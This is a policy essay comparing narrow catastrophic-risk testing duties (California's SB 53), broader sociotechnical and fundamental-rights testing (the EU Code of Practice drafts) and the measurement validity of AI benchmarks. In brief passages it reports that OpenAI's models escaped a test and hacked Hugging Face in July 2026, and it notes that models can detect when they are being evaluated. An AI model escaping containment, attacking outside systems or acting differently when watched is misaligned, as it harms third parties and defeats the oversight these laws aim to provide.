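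Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI fits this pattern poorly. The product is hard to define, many parties shape it during its life, and the possible harms can be too uncertain for anyone to assign them probabilities. A test can show that a model answers difficult questions about viruses, but it can't estimate the chance of an attack the way a trial estimates the chance of liver damage. Bommasani and colleagues add that evaluation techniques are immature and that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so the results may understate the danger.

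These problems would matter most under a licensing system, where a regulator has to approve or reject each model. Current US state laws require less. The problems also affect broad testing duties at least as much as narrow ones. Testers checking whether a model can help with biological weapons know roughly where to look, but they would have no comparable guide if they had to find any possible social harm. The case for testing dangerous capabilities is mainly that these tests, though weak, can produce some relevant evidence before release, whereas for many social effects there is little to measure at that stage.

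### Stating and enforcing a narrow duty

A narrow law is easier to pass and comply with. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, presents the bill as turning leading developers' existing promises into law for a small number of well-resourced companies. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at about five to eight. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law for leaving room to experiment while giving the state the information it needs. Some supporters of narrow laws also worry that wider duties would take effort away from testing for catastrophes.

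Recent political history supports limiting required tests to catastrophic capabilities. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill became law without many of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, including the shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act. He wants the federal government to focus on the most serious threats from the most advanced companies and leave states free to regulate how people use AI. He also likes that the bill matches scrutiny to size. He compares a compliance audit to glancing at a student's essay to see that it answers the question, and a verifier's judgement to grading the argument.

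But a narrow duty can still be vague. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. It is hard for a developer to violate this duty except by saying nothing, making misleading statements or ignoring its own plan.

A law can also be too narrow for its own purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to trigger SB 53's reporting requirement, and that Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted the original, broader bill. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had opposed the law but later asked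 the state to strengthen it. A model breaking into another company's systems is close to what the law's supporters fear most. California could fix this by lowering the threshold for harm, without adding any duty to study users or society.

### Ball's objection to impact assessments

Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, gives the best defence of the claim that most other harms depend on deployers and users. His essay *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, written for the newsletter Hyperdimensional after the November 2024 election, criticises Colorado's SB 205 and similar proposals in Virginia, Texas, Connecticut and California. These would require AI developers and many of the businesses that use AI to write impact assessments and risk management plans, and to consider unintended as well as deliberate discrimination. By February 2025, a dozen state legislatures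 were considering broadly similar laws (Ball, 2025, *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*).

Ball accepts that an impact assessment can make sense for a system with one purpose. Suppose a bank trains a simple model on its past loans to predict who will repay. The records will reflect old discrimination, since until 1974 American lenders could refuse a loan to a woman who had no male co-signer. The bank knows exactly how it will use the model, and adopting it is already slow and expensive, so the bank can reasonably stop to check for bias.

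He then imagines a dentist who tries a general-purpose model to save time on paperwork. The model fills in the forms and writes software to automate the office. Within a minute it has also designed a pricing system that could raise revenue by 11–14%. Some of this could affect what patients from a protected group pay, so the dentist would have to write an assessment describing the purpose, intended uses and benefits of a system that the dentist has barely begun to understand. Writing it requires experience with the model, which the dentist can't get in the business until the assessment is done.

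Ball expects businesses to respond by centralising decisions about AI, sending proposals through cautious committees, monitoring how employees use it, and sticking to old plans because any change means more paperwork. He thinks people would get fewer of the technology's benefits and doubts they would be any safer. He wants legislators to exempt general-purpose generative models completely and to limit the definition of discrimination to intentional acts.

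The objection applies even more strongly to developers. A dentist at least knows the practice and its patients, but the company that built the model would have to imagine every dentist, bank and school that might use it, and every way each might treat someone unfairly. It could easily produce a long list of conceivable harms without measuring any of them.

This is a strong argument against requiring developers to predict every use, but a weaker one against requiring them to test anything beyond catastrophic capabilities. A developer can test whether a model rates identical job applications differently under different names without knowing which employers will use the model. The test would cost little and provide relevant evidence, though it wouldn't show how many applicants lose jobs. Ball was also predicting the effects of these laws, because Colorado's had not yet taken effect. One reader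 replied that the dentist shouldn't be reorganising a business around a system without knowing whether it was trustworthy.

Ball's proposed exemption could also mean that nobody looks for unintended discrimination. Developers wouldn't have to because it depends on how the model is used, and small businesses wouldn't have to because they can't understand the model. Ball points out that people could still sue under existing civil rights law, but they would first need evidence that the model had treated them differently.

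### "Trust but verify"

Supporters of SB 53 generally see it as a first law and want it to produce evidence for better ones. Bommasani and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from the international scientific review. Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for proof, they may be too late to prevent the harm.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach. Because developers know the most about their models, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to publish what they do. Outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports help check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write later rules. For incident reporting, Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because too many reports can make the important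 ones hard to find. Officials would review the reports regularly and widen the definition where necessary. Singer, one of the report's lead writers, also saw the finished law, SB 53, as a starting point. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called it a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. In November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues argued that SB 53 should not be the "final chapter" and that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

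So far California has relied more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer state laws on outside auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of government-approved verifiers, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire one. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend options for mandatory verification, auditors based inside companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting.

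Brookings asks whether companies' reports will be useful or turn into boilerplate. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), doubts that disclosure is enough even if the reports are good. It wants agencies to be able to set binding standards. It also preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

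The Hugging Face incident partly supports both sides. California reconsidered its rules within a year of SB 53 taking effect, which is how the design is supposed to work. But the incident that exposed the gap fell below the law's reporting threshold, which shows that a disclosure system can miss the events that would reveal its scope is too narrow.

### Assumptions about attackers in capability thresholds

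One reply to the narrow view is that dangerous capabilities depend on people as well as on the model. Companies' own thresholds, reported by Bommasani and colleagues in 2025, reflect this. Anthropic required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon of mass destruction. OpenAI asked whether a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. One of Google's thresholds covered models that could cut the cost of a major cyberattack by a factor of ten or more.

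Each threshold depends on assumptions about what the attacker already knows, what equipment they have and what they could do without the model. If those assumptions are wrong, a developer can measure the model's answers accurately and still misjudge the danger. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the general point by distinguishing the safety of a knife from the safety of a knife on a playground.

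A defender of this limit can answer that developers can manage a few assumptions about attackers. They can specify a biology graduate with no laboratory experience and test for that case, but they can't specify hundreds of millions of ordinary users in the same way. This seems right, but it makes the difference between catastrophic and other harms a matter of degree. It also means that a law limited to catastrophes might still need human uplift studies. King, who supports a narrow federal law, concedes that the model may eventually be the wrong thing to regulate, because controls on it wouldn't cover how companies customise it or how it behaves once deployed. He thinks the FRONTIER Act's system of outside verifiers could still work if that happens.

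### Harms that remain unmeasured

Another reply is that a law limited to catastrophes could leave other harms understudied. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average was 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce them, and 15% for the effects of models after release, the lowest of any area. The scores predate SB 53, so the law didn't cause the difference, but it could easily widen it. Companies hire staff to produce the reports that the law requires, and evaluators develop tests that companies will pay for. If the law covers only catastrophes, knowledge about them will grow faster than knowledge about other harms. Legislators who wait for more evidence before imposing other duties may find that nobody has collected it.

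Others besides developers could supply that evidence. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers may not know how people use their models, especially when anyone can download them. They suggest that companies that host models could publish usage figures, or that government agencies could monitor the market. A supporter of narrow duties for developers can consistently favour broad duties for others, but the case for narrow duties is much weaker where nobody else has a duty to provide the evidence.

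The California report gives good reasons to examine frontier models early and to check what companies say about them, but it doesn't argue that the harms it leaves out matter less. It takes no position on any bill and interprets Newsom's request as mainly about frontier models. The report says that it does not cover AI's effects on work, the environmental effects of data centres or the full range of ways people can misuse AI, and it treats comments on particular uses of AI as outside its scope. It presents these subjects as needing further work, and it describes a model's observed effects after release as a promising basis for deciding which developers to regulate, despite the practical difficulties.

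## The case for testing effects on people, rights and institutions

Many AI ethics researchers and rights organisations think that the usual tests leave out most of what makes a model harmful. In this view, which they call sociotechnical, harm comes from a model together with the people who use it and the institutions that adopt it, so nobody can certify a model as safe by examining only the model. They also argue that choosing which dangers to test for is a political decision, and that the people a model affects should have a say in it. The EU's Code of Practice is the best-documented example of such a decision, because its drafters published three drafts before the final text and changed their minds about discrimination along the way.

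### Harm from a model and its setting

*Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from the New York research institute Data & Society, summarises a policy brief by Brian Chen and Jacob Metcalf. They argue that a technology's safety in the real world always depends on bureaucracy, human labour, social conventions and power as well as on technical design.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a set of comments from the company that hosts AI models, mentions systems that vendors market as summarising a person's history well enough to decide on unemployment benefits. Suppose a benefits office buys one, and 97% of its summaries are correct. Managers then halve the time caseworkers spend on each file, so caseworkers stop opening the original records. The remaining errors fall mostly on people with unusual work histories, who can't find out why they lost their benefits.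 No test of the model would have revealed the staffing decision, and a more accurate model might have encouraged managers to cut even more time. Hugging Face expects most large-scale harm to be unintended and to come from careless deployment of this kind.

Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues describe mistakes that designers make when they treat a social problem as a technical one, such as ignoring how a new tool changes the organisation around it or assuming that some technical solution must be appropriate. A capability test can show which of two models summarises files better, but not whether an office would do better without either.

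People who hold this view don't want to abolish model testing. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, wanted research on both technical audits and controlled tests with people. Some also think the narrow approach undermines its own purpose. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues that a society unable to prevent today's harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, is badly prepared to trace the more complicated consequences of a catastrophe. Dealing with today's harms could plausibly build skills such as investigating incidents, but it is less clear that learning to measure bias in hiring would help anyone test whether a model can assist with biological weapons.

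### The politics of a risk list

Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued at a Stanford meeting that power determines what people recognise as a risk (Valenzuela and Harding, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). A company that writes its own list of risks will tend to include the dangers that its staff worry about and know how to measure. Hugging Face made this complaint about the first draft of the EU Code, which it thought favoured risks that a few large developers had already chosen, defined and measured without outside scrutiny.

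A list of risks matters even when developers are free to add to it. CDT Europe's *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024), from the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that developers will attend to the listed risks first, and that a small company may have no resources left for others.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT gave the Stanford workshop a more formal argument, based on work with Simon Zhuang. If someone cares about ten things but tells an optimiser to maximise only six, then under fairly mild assumptions the optimiser eventually makes that person arbitrarily worse off, because it gains on the six by sacrificing the other four. The same mathematics implies that if ten people each care about one of those things, the people left out do worse than if nobody had optimised anything. Audience members questioned whether the result would hold in real systems,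 where the things people care about often depend on each other. A legal duty to run certain tests is also a much weaker force than an optimiser, though it could similarly draw a safety team's limited time away from what the tests omit.

Even if the choice is political, evidence still matters, and the critics relied on it themselves. CDT Europe argued that research had documented bias in existing models, while the added danger from AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons was still unclear. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (March 2025) proposed making three of the four compulsory risks in the third draft optional. It described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

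That incident badly weakens the case for leaving out dangers until there is good evidence of them, but not the case for including discrimination, for which evidence already existed. Hugging Face wasn't neutral, either, since many small developers who share models on its platform would struggle to pay for the required tests. Its critics could fairly say that its preferred list was political too.

### How affected people could take part

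Png wants affected communities to help govern AI, including people in poorer countries who don't yet use it. Serena Oduro and Tamara Kneese of Data & Society want governments to hire more people trained in the social sciences and humanities. Hugging Face wants independent researchers to study the risks under the direction of a public body, such as the scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office, while developers supply the information.

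Valenzuela and Harding describe two methods AI companies have already tried. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind presented STELA, in which researchers choose examples of a model's output, focus groups discuss them, the researchers turn the discussions into rules, and experts in fields such as human rights review the rules. The participants came from four groups the researchers considered marginalised in the United States: women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos. The resulting rules differed in important ways from those developers had written, and participants said the process made them feel empowered.

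Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a model and propose their own. The researchers kept the principles with enough support and trained a model on them. This model performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's principles and showed slightly less bias on a standard benchmark.

Both projects asked people how a model should behave, not what a developer should test, but their methods could be adapted fairly easily. Researchers could show focus groups some planned uses of a model and ask what might go wrong. Experts could then work out which of those fears a study could investigate. A group of benefit claimants might well raise the problem of appeals, which a machine-learning team could easily miss.

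The harder problem is who has the authority to make these decisions. Audience members at the workshop asked whether a company can legitimately run a democratic exercise about its own product, especially when its researchers still write the final rules. They also worried that keeping only widely supported principles would favour the majority. That would be a serious flaw when choosing which risks to rights to test, because rights are supposed to protect people whom the majority might ignore. Somebody also has to decide who speaks for a community and when to stop consulting.

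### Discrimination in the drafts of the EU Code

The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of the Code. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, including companies, academics, rights groups and representatives of EU governments. The table shows how the four versions of the Code covered discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights.

| Version | Risks that every signatory had to assess | Discrimination | Privacy and sexual abuse images |
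|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, late 2024 | Six | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Privacy optional; treatment of abuse images left open |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Developers had to consider them |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Optional | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Four | Developers must consider it, but analyse it further only if they find it systemic | Same as discrimination |

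CDT Europe was dissatisfied even with the first draft. It said the term "large-scale" could lead developers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, and that "illegal" tied the duty to laws whose application to AI was still uncertain. It also wanted the list to include privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept both qualifiers. It added an example, the widespread use of models in important automated decisions, and excluded deliberate misuse. It also published the considerations behind the list, including whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. In the final Code, that condition excludes many social harms. Discrimination never fitted the condition well, and the draft attributed this risk to a model's propensities.

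The third draft put discrimination on a list of risks for "potential consideration", along with privacy, abuse images and threats to democratic processes. It required developers to define risk tiers, including an unacceptable tier, only for the four risks that remained compulsory.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the drafters added a condition that lawmakers hadn't intended in the AI Act. Once a model was powerful enough to fall under the rules, a risk counted only if it came from the capabilities that made the model powerful. CDT thought the scale of a model's use should count as well, since a flaw in a widely used model can reappear in thousands of products. It also disputed the assumption that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities, citing research that found larger models understood African American English better but could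 be more prejudiced against the dialect.

The legislators who had negotiated the Act also protested, writing to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, that they had never meant to make the assessment of rights risks voluntary. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) summarises the legislators' argument that a systemic risk can also result simply from large-scale adoption of a model. Caroli had worked on the Act as a European Parliament staff member, and Lazaro Cabrera and Harris took part in drafting the Code.

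Both sides can cite the Act. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which supports the drafters. But its preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of such risks, which supports the legislators. A preamble can help to interpret an EU law but can't override its articles, so the drafters' reading was at least defensible. The definition didn't force that reading on them, though, since they had made assessing discrimination compulsory in the first two drafts under the same definition.

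*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Virkkunen from 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other rights groups and researchers, objected that a process for discovering risks had become one in which developers selected them. It pointed out that independent evaluators would examine only the risks the developer had identified. A developer that overlooked discrimination would therefore face no outside test for it.

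The critics won part of what they wanted. The final text, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, labels no risk "optional". Developers must consider discrimination, privacy and both kinds of abuse image when they look for systemic risks. If they decide one of these is systemic, they must set criteria for accepting it, whereas the third draft required risk tiers only for the four compulsory risks. But discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, and a developer can still set it aside on the grounds that it is not specific to advanced capabilities.

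The chairs defended this limit when the Commission published the Code. They asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They also said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

This history complicates the case for participation. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), the consumer organisation BEUC praised the chairs for their openness and for holding a workshop with civil society. Rights groups could comment on every draft, but they lost on the point that mattered most to them. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blame corporate pressure, and report that a workshop participant spoke of reducing the demands on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. Whatever the cause, consultation gave these groups no power to decide, and most of them were professional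 organisations that spoke on behalf of affected people.

### Whether developers or downstream companies should assess these harms

The drafters had a practical reason for the change as well as a legal one. According to CDT, they explained in the third draft that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws were better suited to the risks they had made optional. The joint letter describes a related argument that rights risks show up more clearly in finished products, so the downstream companies that build those products are better placed to assess them.

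This answer is hard for the critics to reject because it follows from their own premise. If harm depends on the setting, the bank or benefits office that controls the setting should know more about it than the model's developer. Opponents of broad duties make the same point about other risks. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, argued that nobody could reasonably assess harmful manipulation at the model level unless the Code tied it to specific capabilities. Hugging Face, which is on the other side of the debate, also called manipulation too dependent on context for model-level tests.

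Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, replied that regulators set safety standards for car engines and don't certify every vehicle model built with a given engine. The comparison supports testing the shared component, but it isn't quite accurate, because EU manufacturers also need approval for each type of car. That requirement suggests that both the developer and the downstream company should have duties.

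Better replies concern things that downstream companies can't see or change. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that usually only the developer can search its training data for child abuse images and remove them. CDT notes that the Code didn't require developers to tell downstream companies how they had looked for bias in that data. CDT also found that the AI Act requires makers of high-risk products to manage only the risks they can reduce through their own design or by providing information, so a bias built into someone else's model may be nobody's responsibility.

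Some harms are also invisible from inside any one company. Hugging Face called for research on how biases add up when the same model is used for many purposes. Suppose one model screens a woman's job application, assesses her loan and checks her benefit claim, and marks her down slightly each time. Each organisation would see only one small difference, which it might reasonably ignore. A developer or a public authority is more likely to notice the pattern, though the developer would need data from its customers to confirm it.

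In their second draft, the drafters had already divided the work by recognising that a developer can sometimes assess a risk that it can't reduce. A developer could test a model for bias in rating job applications and give employers the results, while each employer remained responsible for its own hiring. The developer's test would be manageable, but it would reveal little about the managers and caseworkers who are central to the sociotechnical argument.

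### What result would block a release

A test can influence a release only if someone has decided what counts as failing. CDT liked the third draft's requirement that developers define an unacceptable level for each compulsory risk and a process for withholding a model that reaches it. It wanted the same safeguard for fundamental rights but didn't suggest a level. CDT Europe's earlier submission, the joint letter and Hugging Face's comments don't suggest one either.

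The omission matters because Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues consider discrimination "near-inevitable" unless developers actively look for it and reduce it. If any measurable bias were enough to stop a release, hardly any model could reach the market. A usable rule would have to say how large a difference is too large, between which groups, in which languages and for which tasks. CDT Europe had good reasons for wanting to drop the word "illegal", but the word referred to a body of law that could help answer those questions. Without it, somebody has to set the limits without that law as a guide.

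The critics can answer that the Code doesn't set release thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks either. Developers choose those thresholds and justify them to the AI Office, and they could do the same for discrimination. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls rights risks uniquely vague. But it is hard to reconcile with the critics' other claim, because choosing a threshold for discrimination is the kind of political choice they don't trust companies to make.

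They say less about who should decide instead. Hugging Face would let a public scientific panel direct research into risks, but it doesn't propose giving the panel power over releases. Png's idea of shared governance would go further, but the workshop report doesn't say whether affected communities could veto a model. CDT complained that the third draft didn't require outside assessors to look for risks the developer had missed. Adding that requirement would reveal more harms, but the company would still make the final decision.

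*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields that included discrimination, democratic processes and weapons. In all four risk areas it covered, more than 60% agreed on the value of risk assessments before deployment and of third-party audits. This gives some support to assessment before release, but the survey measured expert opinion, not whether these measures had prevented any harm.

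The critics' case is stronger for duties that don't depend on a pass mark. A developer can remove abuse images from its training data without first deciding how many would be acceptable. It can also publish what it knows about a model's biases, so that an employer or benefits office can't later claim it had no warning. Rules like these would rarely stop a release, but they would give regulators and courts evidence when a deployed system treats someone unfairly.

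## The case for proving that tests measure the risks the law names

Supporters of narrow duties and supporters of broad ones disagree about which risks developers should test for. Researchers who study measurement argue that, under either approach, a test named after a risk may measure something else. If a "manipulation" test measures how well a model writes, requiring it won't help a regulator judge the risk of manipulation, and neither will requiring more tests like it.

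Two papers set out this view. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, compare AI testing with older fields such as car and drug safety. Neither paper proposes a law, but together they suggest that legislators should first check whether existing tests measure what the law names, then decide which tests to add.

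### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and media bias. Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier developed for political science in 2001. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as "manipulation".
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the word to things a tester can observe.
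3. The measurement instrument is the procedure for observing them, such as a questionnaire, instructions for human raters or a rule for adding up results.
4. The measurement is the score.

The main example is text that demeans social groups. The testers first choose the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then use research from linguistics and psychology to list patterns that make text demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The indicator for each pattern is the number of times it occurs in a model's output, and the score is the sum of these counts. The testers settle all this before they decide whether linguists, members of the groups or paid online workers should do the counting.

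Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only in general terms, so the online workers who contributed to them had to rely on their own ideas. Those workers could disagree about whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

Writing the definition down separately also makes it easier for affected people to take part. Few people can find a mistake in a scoring script, but someone with a disability could read the list of demeaning patterns and point out that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

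*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas, 2024) adds that testers should define the context and the metric as explicitly as the concept. A bias score means little unless readers know which uses of the model it covers and how the testers calculated it.

### Measuring harmful manipulation

In everyday use, manipulation can include lying, flattery, making someone feel guilty and some kinds of advertising. People disagree about whether a doctor who frightens a patient into giving up smoking is manipulating them. The EU's Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) defines the risk of manipulation more narrowly, as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. But the Code doesn't explain what a tester would observe when someone's beliefs have become distorted, so each developer has to complete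 the definition.

A developer might decide that a conversation distorts a person's belief if their answer to a factual question becomes less accurate and they didn't notice the attempt to influence them. The indicators would be the change in accuracy, whether the person noticed, and the number of false statements the model made. The instrument would be a randomised experiment with questionnaires before and after the conversation, and fact-checkers to read the transcripts. The measurement might be an average fall in accuracy of six points on a 100-point scale.

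In a simpler test, people rate how strongly they agree with a political claim before and after talking to the model, and the average change serves as a manipulation score. Suppose two models each move opinion on a new tax by ten points, one by quoting accurate figures and the other by inventing them. They get the same score, although only the second has distorted anyone's beliefs. The test measures persuasion, which can be a means of manipulation but is also part of honest teaching and campaigning.

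Cheaper versions of the test could measure other things by mistake. If another AI model plays the voter, the score may depend on how agreeable that model is. If experts grade the arguments, the score may reflect the quality of the writing. A model that refuses political requests could score close to zero but be highly persuasive once someone bypassed the refusals. None of these tests involves reaching a large population. Since the Code lets developers base release decisions partly on such scores, these errors could affect whether a model goes on sale.

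### Kinds of validity

Nobody has a true manipulation score to compare a test against, so no single check can establish construct validity. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of partial evidence for it, which the table applies to a persuasion test.

| Kind of validity | What the tester asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look reasonable? | A communications researcher may doubt that changing people's opinions of breakfast cereals is relevant to elections. |
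| Content | Do the definition and the test cover the important parts of the concept, and nothing else? | A test that uses a single message leaves out long, personalised conversations. |
| Convergent | Do scores resemble those from trusted tests of the same or similar concepts? | Models that do well with simulated voters should also do well in experiments with people. |
| Discriminant | Do scores differ from those for unrelated concepts? | If models rank in the same order on a test of prose style, the testers may have measured writing skill. |
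| Hypothesis | Do scores fit what researchers already know? | If earlier research shows that firmly held views change less, the test should find smaller changes on those topics. |
| Predictive | Do scores predict related events outside the test? | Among equally popular models, those with higher scores should turn up more often in real influence campaigns. |
| Consequential | What happens because people use the test? | A developer may lower its score by making the model refuse to help charities write honest appeals. |

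Mathematics benchmarks can lack discriminant validity. Wallach and colleagues cite research in which models' mathematical reasoning scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data, which should be unrelated to reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) assesses the convergent and discriminant validity of 56 benchmarks.

Construct validity is easy to confuse with internal and external validity. Internal validity is how accurate a result is within the test itself. A persuasion experiment would lack it if participants could choose whether to talk to the model, because those who chose to might be easier to persuade. An experiment lacks external validity if its results don't hold elsewhere, perhaps because paid participants read every message carefully and voters at home don't. An experiment could have both and still lack construct validity, because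 it could measure honest persuasion instead of the risk the law names.

Evidence that a test is valid also applies only to a particular use. Researchers who validated a test on English customer-service conversations would have to check it again before using it on Polish election messages.

### Weaknesses in published benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) is the largest review of construct validity in language-model benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, most from 2018 to 2024, and used keywords and an AI model to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts recorded how each benchmark's creators defined the concept, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified their conclusions.

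Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Definitions were often contested in benchmarks for alignment, which test whether models behave as people intend, because these benchmarks measured concepts such as "harmlessness". Of all the papers, 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the others couldn't easily tell a real difference from chance.

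Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, as an example of a fairly good benchmark. Its creators defined the task clearly, wrote new problems and ran the models several times. But later researchers found that models did much worse on other problems of the same kind, probably because GSM8K's problems had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but are more doubtful about using it as evidence of logical reasoning.

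These percentages depend on judgement. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it doesn't show how well developers' own tests for weapons or cyberattacks work. It still gives good reason to ask developers for evidence that their tests are valid.

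### Benchmark questions and the EU's four risks

*Bench-2-CoP*, which sorted nearly 195,000 benchmark questions into the EU's categories, shows how a count of tests can mislead. The researchers used an AI model to assign questions to capabilities and propensities, after checking its answers against experts' labels for 597 questions. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities belong to which of its four compulsory risks, so the researchers made those links themselves. By their count, 88.2% of the questions were relevant to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% to cyberattacks and 0.4% to loss of control.

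Only 642 of the questions counted under harmful manipulation tested a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, so the risk is less well covered than it looks. Almost all the others concerned the tendency to make things up (104,640) or discriminatory bias (56,249). Most of the questions about making things up came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, which the researchers included because a model can answer a factual question wrongly. But a model that gets a history question wrong may just not know the answer. A model that knows more history would score better and might also be better at manipulating people. The 88.2% may also count some questions more than once, since a question could belong to several categories.

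*Bench-2-CoP* criticises the MMLU questions as a shallow test of making things up, but concludes that the industry is well equipped to measure risks from misinformation and stereotyping. That conclusion is too generous for the risk that a model could distort the beliefs of a large population. The low figures for the other three risks are more convincing as a description of these six public benchmarks, because the sorting is unlikely to have missed thousands of questions about weapons.

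### Single tries and consistent performance

Even with a good definition and suitable questions, the choice of metric can greatly change the result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks formed 136 groups of four close variants, and each model attempted every task six times.

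The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would succeed on all sixteen tries, four for each variant in a group. By this estimate, the same five models averaged 85.8%. The best model reached 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 reached 18.6%.

A few errors can greatly lower a model's consistency score. Suppose a model tries each of four variants six times and makes one error. Its single-try accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%. Its consistency score is the estimated chance that it gets all sixteen answers right when four attempts are chosen from each variant. Only five of the fifteen ways to choose four attempts at the variant with the error leave the error out, so that chance is one in three. Differences between models grow in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on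 single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed while they were writing the benchmark, so its error rates don't represent everyday use. The tasks also aren't dangerous, and visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. For frontier AI laws, the study is mainly useful as a warning that a single-try score can hide unreliable behaviour.

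The right metric depends on the risk. Someone trying to make a pathogen can ask the same question many times and may need only one good answer, so a tester should estimate the chance of at least one success in many tries. A safeguard against that person has to work every time, so the tester should measure how consistently it does. For a mass influence campaign, the average effect of each conversation may matter most. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to define the metric, among other things, so a developer that reports "95%" would also need to say which of these it calculated.

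### How a regulator could check validity under the Code

In November 2024, Paskov, Berglund and Smith found that no standards existed for the quality of general-purpose AI evaluations, although the EU's AI Act already made such evaluations compulsory. They proposed criteria that included internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The final Code requires all three in a developer's full assessment, but not in the lighter tests between assessments.

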